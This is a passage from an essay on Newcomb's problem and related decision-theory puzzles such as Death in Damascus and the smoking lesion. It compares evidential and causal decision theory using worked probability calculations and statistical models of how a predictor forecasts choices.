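| Take one box | Take one box | One-boxing |
| Take both | Take both | Two-boxing |
| Take one box | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one box | Neither |

If you follow the last policy, you take both boxes when the predictor forecasts one-boxing and one box when it forecasts two-boxing. The predictor cannot be right, even if it knows everything about you and has unlimited time. Neal considers such cases "not entirely coherent" and points out that, unlike in the standard problem, the forecast helps to cause your choice.

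Arbital avoids the difficulty by changing the rule so that the predictor provides the million if and only if it forecasts that you would take one box on seeing the million. Whether you would do so has a definite answer for all four policies. But the predictor's record then covers only people who saw the million, because the others never faced the situation that the forecast was about. Arbital describes some of them insisting that they would have taken one box. Nobody can check this, but they are probably wrong, given how accurate the predictor has been with everyone else.

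Once you see the million, you should take both boxes under both evidential and causal decision theory. Taking only one can't make the million more likely to be there, because you already know it is. If you imagine taking both, you conclude that the predictor has made a mistake, not that the box is empty. Arbital makes the predictor slightly fallible because, if it could never be wrong, taking both boxes in front of a visible million would have probability 0, and the ratio that defines your conditional credences would be undefined.

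People who reason in this way seldom see the million, because a good predictor foresees that they would take both boxes. They would be richer if they could commit beforehand to taking one box. Arbital reports that some newer decision theories evaluate the whole policy rather than the single act, and therefore recommend one-boxing even when the million is visible.

### Agents that can simulate the predictor

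You may be able to learn the forecast even when the box is opaque. Suppose the predictor relies on a simple program and you have a copy. You run it on your own file, and it forecasts one-boxing. You now know that the forecast is right if you take one box and wrong if you take both, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If the program forecasts two-boxing, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, and the values are $0 and $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes both boxes in either case. Her act would have been evidence about the forecast if she had not run the program, but now she already knows the forecast.

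The predictor can foresee this without following her calculations, using only the facts that she can run its program and that people who know the forecast take both boxes. So it correctly forecasts two-boxing, and she gets $1,000. A player whose computer is too slow to run the program may reasonably set r at 0.9 and win the million. The first player would have done better not to run the program, but she may be unable to resist, because if she can run it, she can also foresee that her choice won't affect what it shows.

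In an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to show you what is in the box before you choose unless you pay £100,000. Suppose you are 95 percent confident in its forecast, whichever choice you finally make. If you follow evidential decision theory and don't look, you will take one box, which is worth £950,000 on average, or £850,000 after the payment. If you do look, you will take both, and the predictor has probably foreseen that, so you expect only £51,000. You should therefore pay, according to evidential decision theory. The textbook traces the point to a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes with or without looking, and would pay nothing.

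Better prediction can also put the predictor at a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, discusses a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A human plays against a machine that can predict her perfectly. Knowing this, she writes 9. The machine predicts her choice, and its best response is to write 1.

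The post then simplifies the game so that each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2, and both get nothing if both choose 2. If the machine predicts the human correctly with probability p, her expected payoff is 2p for choosing 2 and 1 for choosing 1, so she should choose 2 whenever p is above 0.5. The post calls choosing 1 cooperating and choosing 2 defecting. As one reader objected, these payoffs make the game closer to Chicken, in which you should give way if you are sure the other player won't, than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, so being seen to defect wins you no concession, and it leads a conditional cooperator to defect too.

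### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

The logician Haim Gaifman thinks that many of these problems come from treating your own choice as one of the reasons for it. His 1999 paper *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* illustrates the mistake with a loan. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it within weeks with $500 interest. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do, warns Eve that Clive will probably break his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

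For Eve, a kept promise is worth 13, getting back only the $1,000 is worth 7, losing the money is worth −16, and refusing is worth 0. Her own probabilities for the three outcomes of lending are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Cassandra's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2, lending is worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's second prediction wrong. If this error lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would prove Cassandra right and raise Cassandra's weight again, so Eve should refuse, and so on forever.

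Gaifman's solution is that Eve may either use Cassandra's advice to make the choice or use the choice to test Cassandra, but not both in the same deliberation. She should ignore the prediction about herself and refuse the loan. She can add the failed prediction to Cassandra's record afterwards.

He generalises this into an acyclicity principle. Your reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option and its results, but they must not depend essentially on the fact that you are choosing it. The one exception is for what your choice tells other people. For example, you may meet a friend at the airport, even though she needs no help, because you want her to know that you came.

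The principle forbids you to use an estimate of how likely you are to choose something as a reason for choosing it. This gives Gaifman his own argument for the crowding-out thesis. The principle also forbids any probabilistic link between your choice and an event that you judge your choice has no bearing on, because such a link would reintroduce the estimate indirectly. If your credence that the million is there is 0.5, but only 0.1 on the supposition that you take both boxes, Gaifman's inequality commits you to a credence of at least 0.4 that you will take only one.

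This rules out a popular argument for cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, namely that the two of you reason alike, so she will probably do whatever you do. Gaifman adds that the argument undermines itself. If it works, it convinces your twin too. You can then expect her to cooperate, so you would do better by defecting.

Gaifman also disputes Lewis's claim that a mild similarity between two players is enough to bring the average of r₁ and r₂ above 0.5005. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will match only half the time, because the tosses are independent. An average of 0.5005 would mean a correlation of 0.001, and he thinks it would take very strong evidence to establish even that. The comparison shows that similar things need not be correlated, but coins may be a poor model of people who reason. Two calculators working on the same sum will agree every time, although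 neither influences the other. Your twin may be more like a second calculator if your decision comes from shared reasoning, and more like a second coin if it comes from a passing mood.

Although Gaifman argues against cooperation, he takes only one of Newcomb's boxes. In his words, "in the tug of war between causality and agency, agency wins". He imagines people playing the game repeatedly for modest sums, while one-boxers keep finding the larger prize. He thinks that after watching this many times, and playing many rounds yourself, you can no longer believe that your choice is irrelevant to what you will find, even though it doesn't cause it.

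So the principle settles the value of r only after you have decided which events your choice bears on. If you count the forecast as beyond your influence, your act can't be evidence about it, and the average of r₁ and r₂ is 0.5. Gaifman's view allows a value of 0.9. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about which of these views is right.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can ignore her act credence, because two-boxing is the better choice whatever that credence is. Her act credence does matter in Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. A man meets Death in the market in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man rides through the night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as planned. Suppose you are this man, and Death has already forecast where you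 will be and won't change his plans, but you don't know which city he forecast. The more confident you are that you will be in one city, the more likely it seems that Death will be there, and the better the other city looks.

If you forget to update your act credence, you will quickly reach a bad answer. In an example from Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, you start out thinking there is only a 0.01 percent chance you would leave for Aleppo. After Death speaks, you conclude that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city, and you flee. But your calculation left out the fact that fleeing is itself strong evidence that Death is waiting in Aleppo.

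To do the calculation properly, suppose that survival is worth 10, that the journey costs 1, and that Death's forecasts are right 90 percent of the time for either choice. Let x be your credence that you will go to Aleppo. Death is there if you go and he foresaw it, or if you stay and he was mistaken, so the probability that he is in Aleppo is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

Call this a. Causal decision theory holds a fixed when it compares the two acts. Staying saves you if Death is in Aleppo, and going saves you if he isn't:

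staying = 10a

going = 10(1 − a) − 1 = 9 − 10a

These are equal when a = 0.45. Solving 0.1 + 0.8x = 0.45 gives x = 0.4375. Going looks better if you think you are less likely than that to go, and staying looks better if you think you are more likely to go. You can't be certain of either choice and still approve of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses this kind of instability to argue for replacing causal decision theory.

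The problem disappears if Death's accuracy, p, is low enough. If you are certain that you will stay, a is 1 − p, and staying is at least as good as going as long as 10(1 − p) ≥ 9 − 10(1 − p), or p ≤ 0.55. When p is between 0.5 and 0.55, staying is better whatever you think you will do, because going never lowers the risk of meeting Death by enough to justify the journey. When p is above 0.55, staying and going are equally good at some x between 0 and 1.

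| Death's accuracy | Credence in going to Aleppo at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.4375 |
| 0.99 | 0.449 |

A more expensive journey raises the threshold. If it cost 5, staying would be stable up to an accuracy of 0.75. If it cost nothing, the options would tie at x = 0.5, the even mixture that causal decision theory settles on in *Death in Damascus*. That entry also notes that Death can't truthfully warn everyone, because someone may be due to die only if he stays in Damascus, and would flee to safety if warned.

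Evidential decision theory avoids this problem. At an accuracy of 0.9, you have a one in ten chance of surviving in either city, but going also requires a journey. Staying is therefore worth 1 and going is worth 0, so the theory recommends staying.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce treat deliberation as movement towards such a tie. You become more confident that you will choose whichever act currently looks better, a rule that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls Skyrms' law of motion. With Death's accuracy at 0.9, going is ahead of staying by 9 − 20a, or 7 − 16x. At x = 0.2 it is ahead by 3.8, so x rises, and at x = 0.8 it is behind by 5.8, so x falls. If you adjust your credence in small steps, it settles at 7/16, or 0.4375. Joyce favours this process because he thinks you should decide only once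 you have used all your information, including what you can infer about the forecast from your own leanings.

Large steps can take you somewhere else. The textbook describes three boxes, red, green and transparent, which pay as follows.

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

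Suppose the predictor is so good that your credence in each forecast equals your credence in the matching choice. If you begin with equal credences in the three choices, red looks best. But if you then become certain of red, green looks better, and if you become certain of green, transparent looks better. Once you are certain of transparent, all three boxes are worth £100 and you have no reason to change. If you instead adjust your credences gradually, you end up two-thirds confident in red and one-third in green, and both boxes are then worth £110. So the result can depend on how you deliberate, which the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy don't determine.

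Reaching a tie also doesn't settle what to do. Even if you are 43.75 percent confident that you will go to Aleppo, you still have to either go or stay. On a natural reading, either act is now permissible. But as soon as you set out for Aleppo, your credence that Death is there jumps from 0.45 to 0.9, and you wish you had stayed.

The values at the tie are also odd. The causal calculation makes each act worth 4.5. But if Death is right nine times out of ten, people who go to Aleppo with probability 0.4375 survive one time in ten and average about 0.56 after the cost of travel. They would average 4.5 only if their final pick were independent of where Death was waiting, in which case his accuracy would not be 0.9. A causal decision theorist can reply that 4.5 is meant to guide a choice with Death's location held fixed, not to forecast how such people fare.

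Huttegger questions whether deliberation should stop at a tie at all. He considers an evidential decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem who learns about her own leanings as she deliberates. The more she knows about what she wants and believes, the less evidence her act gives her about the forecast. This extends the tickle defence from feelings to beliefs and desires. In Skyrms' model, the link between act and forecast weakens as she becomes certain of either choice. Suppose the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by 3.2x(1 − x), where x is now her credence that she will take one box. This invented formula gives a gap of 0.8 when she is undecided (x = 0.5) and 0 when she is certain of either choice.

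One-boxing looks better as long as the gap is above 0.001, since a thousandth of $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she gives up. So unless she starts out nearly certain that she will take both boxes, her credence that she will take one box rises and settles at about 0.9997. If it goes higher, the gap becomes too small and two-boxing looks better, so her credence falls back to that level.

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that people who need to act won't linger in such a state, and that his model of deliberation ends in two-boxing. Huttegger objects that this builds the chooser's impatience into the theory. He thinks that she stopped too early, because even when the options are tied, her act is still evidence about the forecast, so she has more to find out about herself. If she continues until her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, she takes both boxes. In one version of Huttegger's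 model, she ends up certain that she will take both and that the million is missing whatever she does, so r₂ is 1 and r₁ is 0.

That conclusion depends on her being able to discover everything about herself that the predictor used. If the predictor relied on a brain scan, she might not be able to discover some of the evidence by introspection, and the gap between the two probabilities would remain. Huttegger allows for this, claiming only that the two theories agree more often than people had thought, and that they still conflict when a chooser doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

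### Choosing by lot

You can also make yourself hard to predict by tossing a coin. Neal's players set a random device to take one box with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The predictor is 80 percent accurate, yet a player who knows that she chose 0.8 has an r₁ of 1 and an r₂ of 0. Her overall credence that the forecast is right still matches the predictor's accuracy, and Neal suggests requiring only this match when players may randomise.

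She can infer the forecast with certainty from her setting, and her act gives her no further evidence about it. Players who choose 0.8 always find the million and take the extra thousand a fifth of the time, so they average $1,000,200. Players who choose 0.2 average $800. Gaifman would say that choosing the setting was the real decision, and that what the device does afterwards carries it out. If the options are the two settings, the predictor is right every time, r is 1, and evidential decision theory favours 0.8. Causal decision theory favours 0.2, because that setting gives a better chance of the extra thousand whatever the predictor has done.

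Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this as arbitrary as punishing anyone who uses logarithms. He mentions another rule, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which the predictor provides the million with probability p, where p is your probability of taking one box. Your average winnings are then 1,000 + 999,000p. Under evidential decision theory you should set p to 1, and under causal decision theory you should set it to 0, so the original conflict remains. But the prediction matches your choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 0.5 if you toss a fair coin.

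The forum post *How to formalize predictors* considers what a predictor might learn about someone who decides by tossing a coin. If it learned only the odds, and left out the million only for people who were certain to take both boxes, you would have no best choice, because each increase in your probability of taking both would gain you a little until, at exactly 1, you lost the million. If it could foresee how the coin would land, it would have to predict every source of chance you could use. Arbital illustrates how much that would involve with a transparent-box example, where you resolve to take one box if and only if the stock market rises today, then buy shares when you see the million. The post favors a predictor that draws its own random sample from your odds, which amounts to Aaronson's rule. One reader replied that the right answer depends on the predictor's abilities, since a mind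 reader would know only the odds, while something able to predict air currents might foresee an ordinary coin toss.

In the Death in Damascus case, if Death knows only your odds and waits in the likelier city, a fair coin saves you half the time and is worth 4.5 after subtracting the average cost of travel. A coin that sends you to Aleppo with probability 0.4375, the credence at which the options tie, is worth only about 3.9, because Death will wait in Damascus. That credence is therefore not the best probability to use when randomising.

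### Which credences logic rules out

Scriven's argument and the construction against universal predictors limit what a predictor can achieve with certain people, but you can still have a coherent credence about being predicted. If you are sure that you will learn the forecast in time and do the opposite, that credence should be 0. If you can't learn the forecast, or don't want to upset it, both arguments allow a credence of 0.9. The circular reasoning that Gaifman forbids would be a mistake even with coherent credences. In Death in Damascus, every value of x is coherent, although only one is stable for a causal decision theorist who follows her own leanings.

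Logic does rule out some combinations of credences. If you know the forecast, or think your act is no evidence about it, then r₁ and r₂ must add up to 1, so you can't set both to 0.9 on the grounds that the predictor has been right nine times out of ten. This applies to a player who has run the predictor's program, can see the million, or knows how she set her random device. Most players have only the predictor's record, some idea of its method and what they know about themselves, so they have to estimate r from that evidence.

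## Statistical models: what a predictor's record says about your own case

If most players take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing can have an excellent overall record and still be wrong about every one-boxer. Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, argued that "highly reliable" could mean only this kind of overall accuracy, and that Newcomb's problem has no definite solution until someone specifies how reliable the predictor is for each choice. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first assumed that the predictor worked this way. He thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90 percent of the time. He later admitted that he had misjudged how people choose.

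A predictor's overall record tells you more about its accuracy with one-boxers when one-boxers are common. Suppose a predictor has been right about 95 of its last 100 players. At worst, all five mistakes were about one-boxers. If 50 of the players took one box, it was still right about at least 90 percent of them. If 20 did, it was right about at least 75 percent, and if only five did, it may have been wrong about every one. Neal avoids this problem by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers, so that its overall record measures its skill whatever the mix of players.

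### Two probability models of one problem

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would just take one box, since he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.) There are two ways to break down the probability that a choice and a forecast occur together:

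P(choice and forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast given choice)

P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast) × P(choice given forecast)

Both equations always hold, but Wolpert and Benford add assumptions about who controls each factor. Their one-boxer, called Fearful, assumes that you control the probability of your choice, while the predictor controls its own accuracy, meaning the probability of each forecast given your choice. If the predictor is accurate enough, you should make sure you take one box. Their two-boxer, called Realist, assumes that the predictor controls the probability of each forecast, while you control the probability of your choice given the forecast. Since you don't know the forecast, your choice can't depend on it, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more.

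You can't accept both sets of assumptions at once unless you are certain to choose one of the options. Suppose the predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, and you are equally likely to choose either option. You will then take one box in 90 percent of the cases where it forecast one-boxing, and in 10 percent of the cases where it forecast two-boxing. Under Realist, those two figures must be equal, because the choice is independent of the forecast. But then the forecast is also independent of the choice, so the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers must add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.8.

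Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, since the same conflict arises at almost any accuracy. They add that nothing would change if the predictor made its "prediction" after you chose.

Neal replies that Realist's model leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need that model, since a causal decision theorist can accept that r is 0.9 for both acts and still take both boxes. This seems right, and it also limits the claim about accuracy. The two models conflict at 0.5001 as well as at 0.9, but with the usual sums Fearful should take both boxes at 0.5001 and one box at 0.9. Neither model explains where a figure like 0.9 comes from, or why you should adopt it as your own credence.

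### A predictor that sorts people into groups

Ahmed has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. José Luis Bermúdez asked for a fully described case in which a rational chooser could have the conditional probabilities the problem requires. Neal answers with a predictor that uses only ordinary statistics. Groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything, including how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all took one box equally often.

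Neal's predictor examines each player and looks up their history. It might note whether they were born in North America, whether they have taken a philosophy course, whether they are under 180 centimetres tall, and whether their brain is larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts sort people into 16 categories. They can help predict a choice without influencing it. Height, for example, could be useful because shorter people are more likely to be women, and men and women may choose differently.

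In Neal's main example there are two categories. One contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. The other contains the remaining 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 players, that makes:

| Group | Players | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Small | 200 | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts whatever most people in each group do, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). To make the two percentages equal, it has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 percent of the large group. It is then right about five or six more one-boxers and about 105 fewer two-boxers, which brings its accuracy to 77.0 percent for both. This is the best equal accuracy these groups allow.

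Equal accuracy lowers the overall score from about 870 correct predictions in 1,000 with the obvious method to about 770 with the randomising one. A predictor with no skill that forecast two-boxing for everyone would get about 850 right.

For any number of groups, let w be a group's share of the population, b the proportion of its members who take one box, and f the proportion for whom the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Adding over the groups,

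accuracy for one-boxers = Σ w·b·f ÷ Σ w·b

accuracy for two-boxers = Σ w·(1 − b)·(1 − f) ÷ Σ w·(1 − b)

If b is the same in every group, the two accuracies add up to 1, so the best equal accuracy is 0.5. The predictor's skill comes entirely from differences in b between groups. To reach the best equal accuracy, it sometimes has to forecast the choice that only a minority of a group makes. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, 40 percent of its members take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The best equal accuracy is then 0.941, and to reach it the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94.1 percent of the group, although most of its members take both boxes.

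Neal has the predictor learn the values of b by deceiving a sample of people, because people's answers to hypothetical questions about what they would do are unreliable. The predictor tells the sample that its accuracy is already, say, 0.7, perhaps bribes others to pose as past players, and watches what the sample does. If the results don't allow an accuracy of 0.7, it announces a lower figure to new people, and continues until it can achieve the figure it announces. There might be no such figure above 0.5005. People told 0.7 might be predictable only to 0.65, people told 0.65 only to 0.6, and so on. Neal sees little reason to expect this, since believing in a weaker predictor shouldn't make people harder to predict.

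### When you don't know your group

Suppose you are a player in the main example. You know the groups and the forecasting rule, but not which group you are in, perhaps because membership depends on a gene or brain size. Before you suppose anything about your choice, your credence that you are in the small group is 0.2.

If you suppose that you take one box, that credence rises to 110/150, or 0.733, because most one-boxers are in the small group. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone there and for 13.9 percent of the large group, so

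r₁ = 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770.

If you suppose that you take both, your credence that you are in the large group becomes 760/850, or 0.894, and

r₂ = 0.894 × 0.861 = 0.770.

Your act is evidence about which group you belong to, and therefore about the forecast. These sums repeat the calculation of the predictor's accuracy, so r equals that accuracy. You don't need to know w, b or f. If every combination you consider possible gives an accuracy of 0.770, averaging over them also gives 0.770.

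If you know your group and the rule, your choice is no further evidence about whether the million is there. In the large group, the million is there with probability 0.139 whatever you do, so r₁ is 0.139 and r₂ is 0.861. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth about $139,000 and taking both is worth about $140,000. In the small group, r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, and taking both is again worth $1,000 more. An evidential decision theorist therefore has a reason to take one box only if she doesn't know her group, even though the predictor and its record are the same in either case.

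Neal finds this mistake in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle who is right 99 percent of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. She had said that the oracle asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and her friends had just jeered at another contestant for taking one box. She could therefore infer that the opaque box was empty, and the 99 percent was no guide to what would happen if she took one box. Neal then changes the story so that she is a former intelligence officer who has just begun her studies and doesn't know what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical student, her choice is evidence of what other students would do. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, the oracle could be right about 99 percent of students and still be very bad at predicting people like her.

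The philosopher John Pollock imagined a gene that predicts your choice and a $500 test that would show which group you are in. He argued that you would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so you should save the money and take both now. Ahmed answers that the two choices are different problems, because your act is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards. In a parallel medical case, Neal thinks that evidential decision theory would recommend paying for the test, which he considers irrational. With the figures here, an evidential decision theorist would refuse the test even if it were free, which a critic may find just as odd. If taking the test is no evidence about your group, the million is there with probability 0.311, and taking both boxes afterwards has an expected value of about $312,000 before the fee, compared with $770,000 for taking one box untested.

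### Your choice as a sample of one

You often know which group you are in but not how its members choose, so your own choice is a small piece of evidence about the group. Neal isolates this effect in his impersonal Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts the million in the opaque box if most people would take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You know that either 80 percent or 20 percent would take only the opaque box, and you consider the two equally likely.

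If you see yourself as typical, you are four times as likely to take one box in the first case as in the second. So if you suppose that you take one box, your credence that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same reasoning gives 0.8 for taking both, so r is 0.8 for each act. But the predictor's actual accuracy is 1 for the majority choice and 0 for the other, and you don't know which choice the majority makes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, although everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the usual taunt that two-boxers end up poor doesn't work here.

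The calculation is longer with two groups. Suppose the predictor's stated accuracy is 0.7. You know which group you belong to and what share of the population each group makes up, but you have no idea how often either group takes one box.

1. For each group, treat every one-boxing rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior.
2. Discard the pairs of rates that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible.
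3. Suppose you take one box, and weight each remaining pair by the rate in your own group. If you suppose you take both, weight it by one minus that rate.
4. For each pair, work out how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for your group, and average the results. This gives r₁ if you supposed one-boxing, and 1 − r₂ if you supposed two-boxing.

Neal estimated these averages from a million random points. With uniform priors, r is the same for both acts.

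| Shares of the two groups | r in the first group | r in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

When the groups are the same size, nothing you know distinguishes one from the other, so knowing which is yours makes no difference. If the groups differ in size, the larger one counts for more in the record, and the predictor can reach an accuracy of 0.7 while doing worse with the smaller one. The record is still right on average, since an accuracy of 0.717 for the 80% of people in the larger group and 0.631 for the 20% in the smaller group gives 0.700 overall.

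The uniform prior matters a good deal. In the most extreme case Neal reports, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and before hearing about the predictor's accuracy you expected about 28 percent of the large group and 40 percent of the small group to take one box. If you are in the small group, r₁ is 0.769 but r₂ is only 0.287. To be right about 70 percent of one-boxers, the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for some people, and your group seems more likely to get that forecast. So you expect to find the million even if you take both boxes.

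An evidential decision theorist should still take one box here, but only narrowly. She expects $769,000 from one box and $714,000 from both. The average of r₁ and r₂ is 0.528, which is the lowest in any of Neal's cases with unknown rates but still above the 0.5005 she needs to favor one box. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, she would need 0.55 and should take both. With large prizes, her choice therefore depends much less on her prior than her credence does.

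### Things the predictor doesn't know about you

You also know many things about yourself that the predictor doesn't. You may have read Nozick's paper, or have a headache from thinking about the boxes. Each fact puts you in another group, and the predictor may be more accurate with some of these groups than with others. Deciding which group's statistics to apply to a single case is a version of the reference-class problem. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group with good data, but if you include everything you know about yourself, the narrowest group contains only you, and the predictor has no record with it.

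Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly chosen player from beliefs about the particular person deciding, and only the second kind should guide your choice. Neal adds a private trait to his model to see how far the two can differ. The predictor uses two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of each group has a trait the predictor can't observe. You know whether you have the trait and how common it is, and you start with a uniform prior for the one-boxing rate in each of the four combinations of group and trait. At a stated accuracy of 0.7, r is about 0.735 if you have the trait and 0.562 if you don't.

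The predictor's statistics for your group mostly describe people with the common trait. If you lack it, your choice is weak evidence of what they do, and therefore of the forecast. If half of each group had the trait, r would be 0.700 for everyone. It would also be 0.700 if you didn't know how common the trait was and had no reason to think most people had it.

Neal proves that r equals the stated accuracy whenever your prior treats the groups and traits symmetrically in this way. The proof is sound, but it assumes much of what a sceptical player would question. It shows that you can rely on the record if nothing you know sets you apart, but it doesn't show that anyone is in that position. Neal allows that you might think of a clever, unusual argument for taking both boxes and doubt that the predictor foresaw it. His predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by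 making them so narrow that people with "unusual" traits are common in some of them. Higher accuracy also reduces these doubts. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, you might belong to a tenth of the population that it always gets wrong, but at 99.99 percent that group could contain at most one person in 10,000.

### The tickle defence

If private knowledge can lower r, enough of it might remove the evidence altogether. The tickle defence, discussed earlier with Nozick's would-be academic, relies on this possibility. In the usual example, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan enjoys smoking but would much rather avoid cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, but smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to forbid it.

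According to the defence, the lesion works through a craving, so once Susan notices the craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from the fact that she smokes. The craving screens off her act from the lesion, much as knowing your group and the forecasting rule screens off your choice from the forecast.

Eells extended the argument from cravings to deliberation in general. In his model, as *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes it, a fully rational agent works out which act looks best, leans towards it, treats that leaning as new evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. Eells held that her acts would by then be independent of everything she believed they didn't cause, so in his model she two-boxes however good the predictor's record is.

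Neal objects that a common cause can also affect how people reason. He imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but smokers still get cancer more often than nonsmokers. The lesion must then influence which decision rule people follow, and they have no craving from which they could detect its influence beforehand. Eells ruled this out because he thought a rational person's beliefs and desires determine the correct choice, leaving the lesion nothing to influence. Neal replies that this argument works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational and has made no mistake about decision theory, which people have disagreed about for decades. Perfectly rational players would also all make the same choice, so the predictor would need no skill.

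Neal's objection shows that self-knowledge doesn't always remove the evidence, but self-knowledge may still remove it for some players. Someone who has reasoned causally for years can notice this about herself as easily as Susan notices a craving, and she may learn almost nothing new from her choice. A player who is torn between the arguments learns how she reasons by deciding. So r can differ between two people with the same predictor and the same background, depending on how settled their views are.

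To infer the forecast from facts about yourself, you also need to know how those facts relate to it. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You may know that you bowl well, but you can't infer the forecast from that unless you know whether the predictor uses bowling scores and whether good bowlers tend to take one box.

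Sobel gives another argument against the defence. In his example, he is in a cinema, wants popcorn, and is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal only when there is popcorn, and that he will go for some only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. He notes that the example works equally well if the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn for the customers he expects.

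Suppose r is 0.99 for both acts and Sobel starts out 1 percent confident that he will go to the lobby. His credence that there is popcorn is then about 2 percent. Evidential decision theory recommends going, so he becomes more confident that he will, and when he is 99 percent confident, his credence in popcorn is 98 percent. By then his act may give him no further evidence, as Eells wanted, but he still goes. He has learned nothing about the vendor, because his leaning toward going came from his own calculation and not from the signal, so he should not have treated it as a sign of popcorn.

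The example shows that screening off doesn't always make the two decision theories agree when neither option dominates. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) argues that they would still disagree in some such cases even for ideal agents. The cinema example also illustrates that any use of a predictor's record assumes you reach your choice in much the same way as past players did. Otherwise, the link between their choices and the forecasts doesn't carry over to you.

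### Could you prove the predictor wrong?

Sobel (1988), in *Infallible predictors*, raises the worry that you can't be sure in advance that you are unable to falsify the prediction, whatever it is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set r at exactly 1, but it matters less if the predictor is fallible. In Neal's main example, any of the 110 one-boxers in the small group could have falsified the forecast by taking both boxes, and the predictor was right about them because none did. Being able to falsify a forecast lowers r only if it makes you more likely to do so.

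The worry is stronger if it changes the behavior of many people. If half the players in each group tossed a coin to decide, hoping to be unpredictable, the one-boxing rates would change from 0.05 and 0.55 to 0.275 and 0.525, and the best equal accuracy would fall from 0.770 to about 0.56. A record compiled before the change would be badly out of date. This is why Neal's predictor measures its rates among people who already believe what the real players will believe.

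Finer categories can raise the accuracy again, but only where their members make the same choice. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, far too many to sample one by one. Neal suggests using a statistical model that considers the attributes only in pairs, which needs just 231 parameters, and then testing it on new players. He doesn't think such statistics could ever make prediction nearly perfect, and argues that the predictor would have to simulate each player's thoughts to achieve that.

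## Prediction by simulation: the chance that you are the simulated chooser

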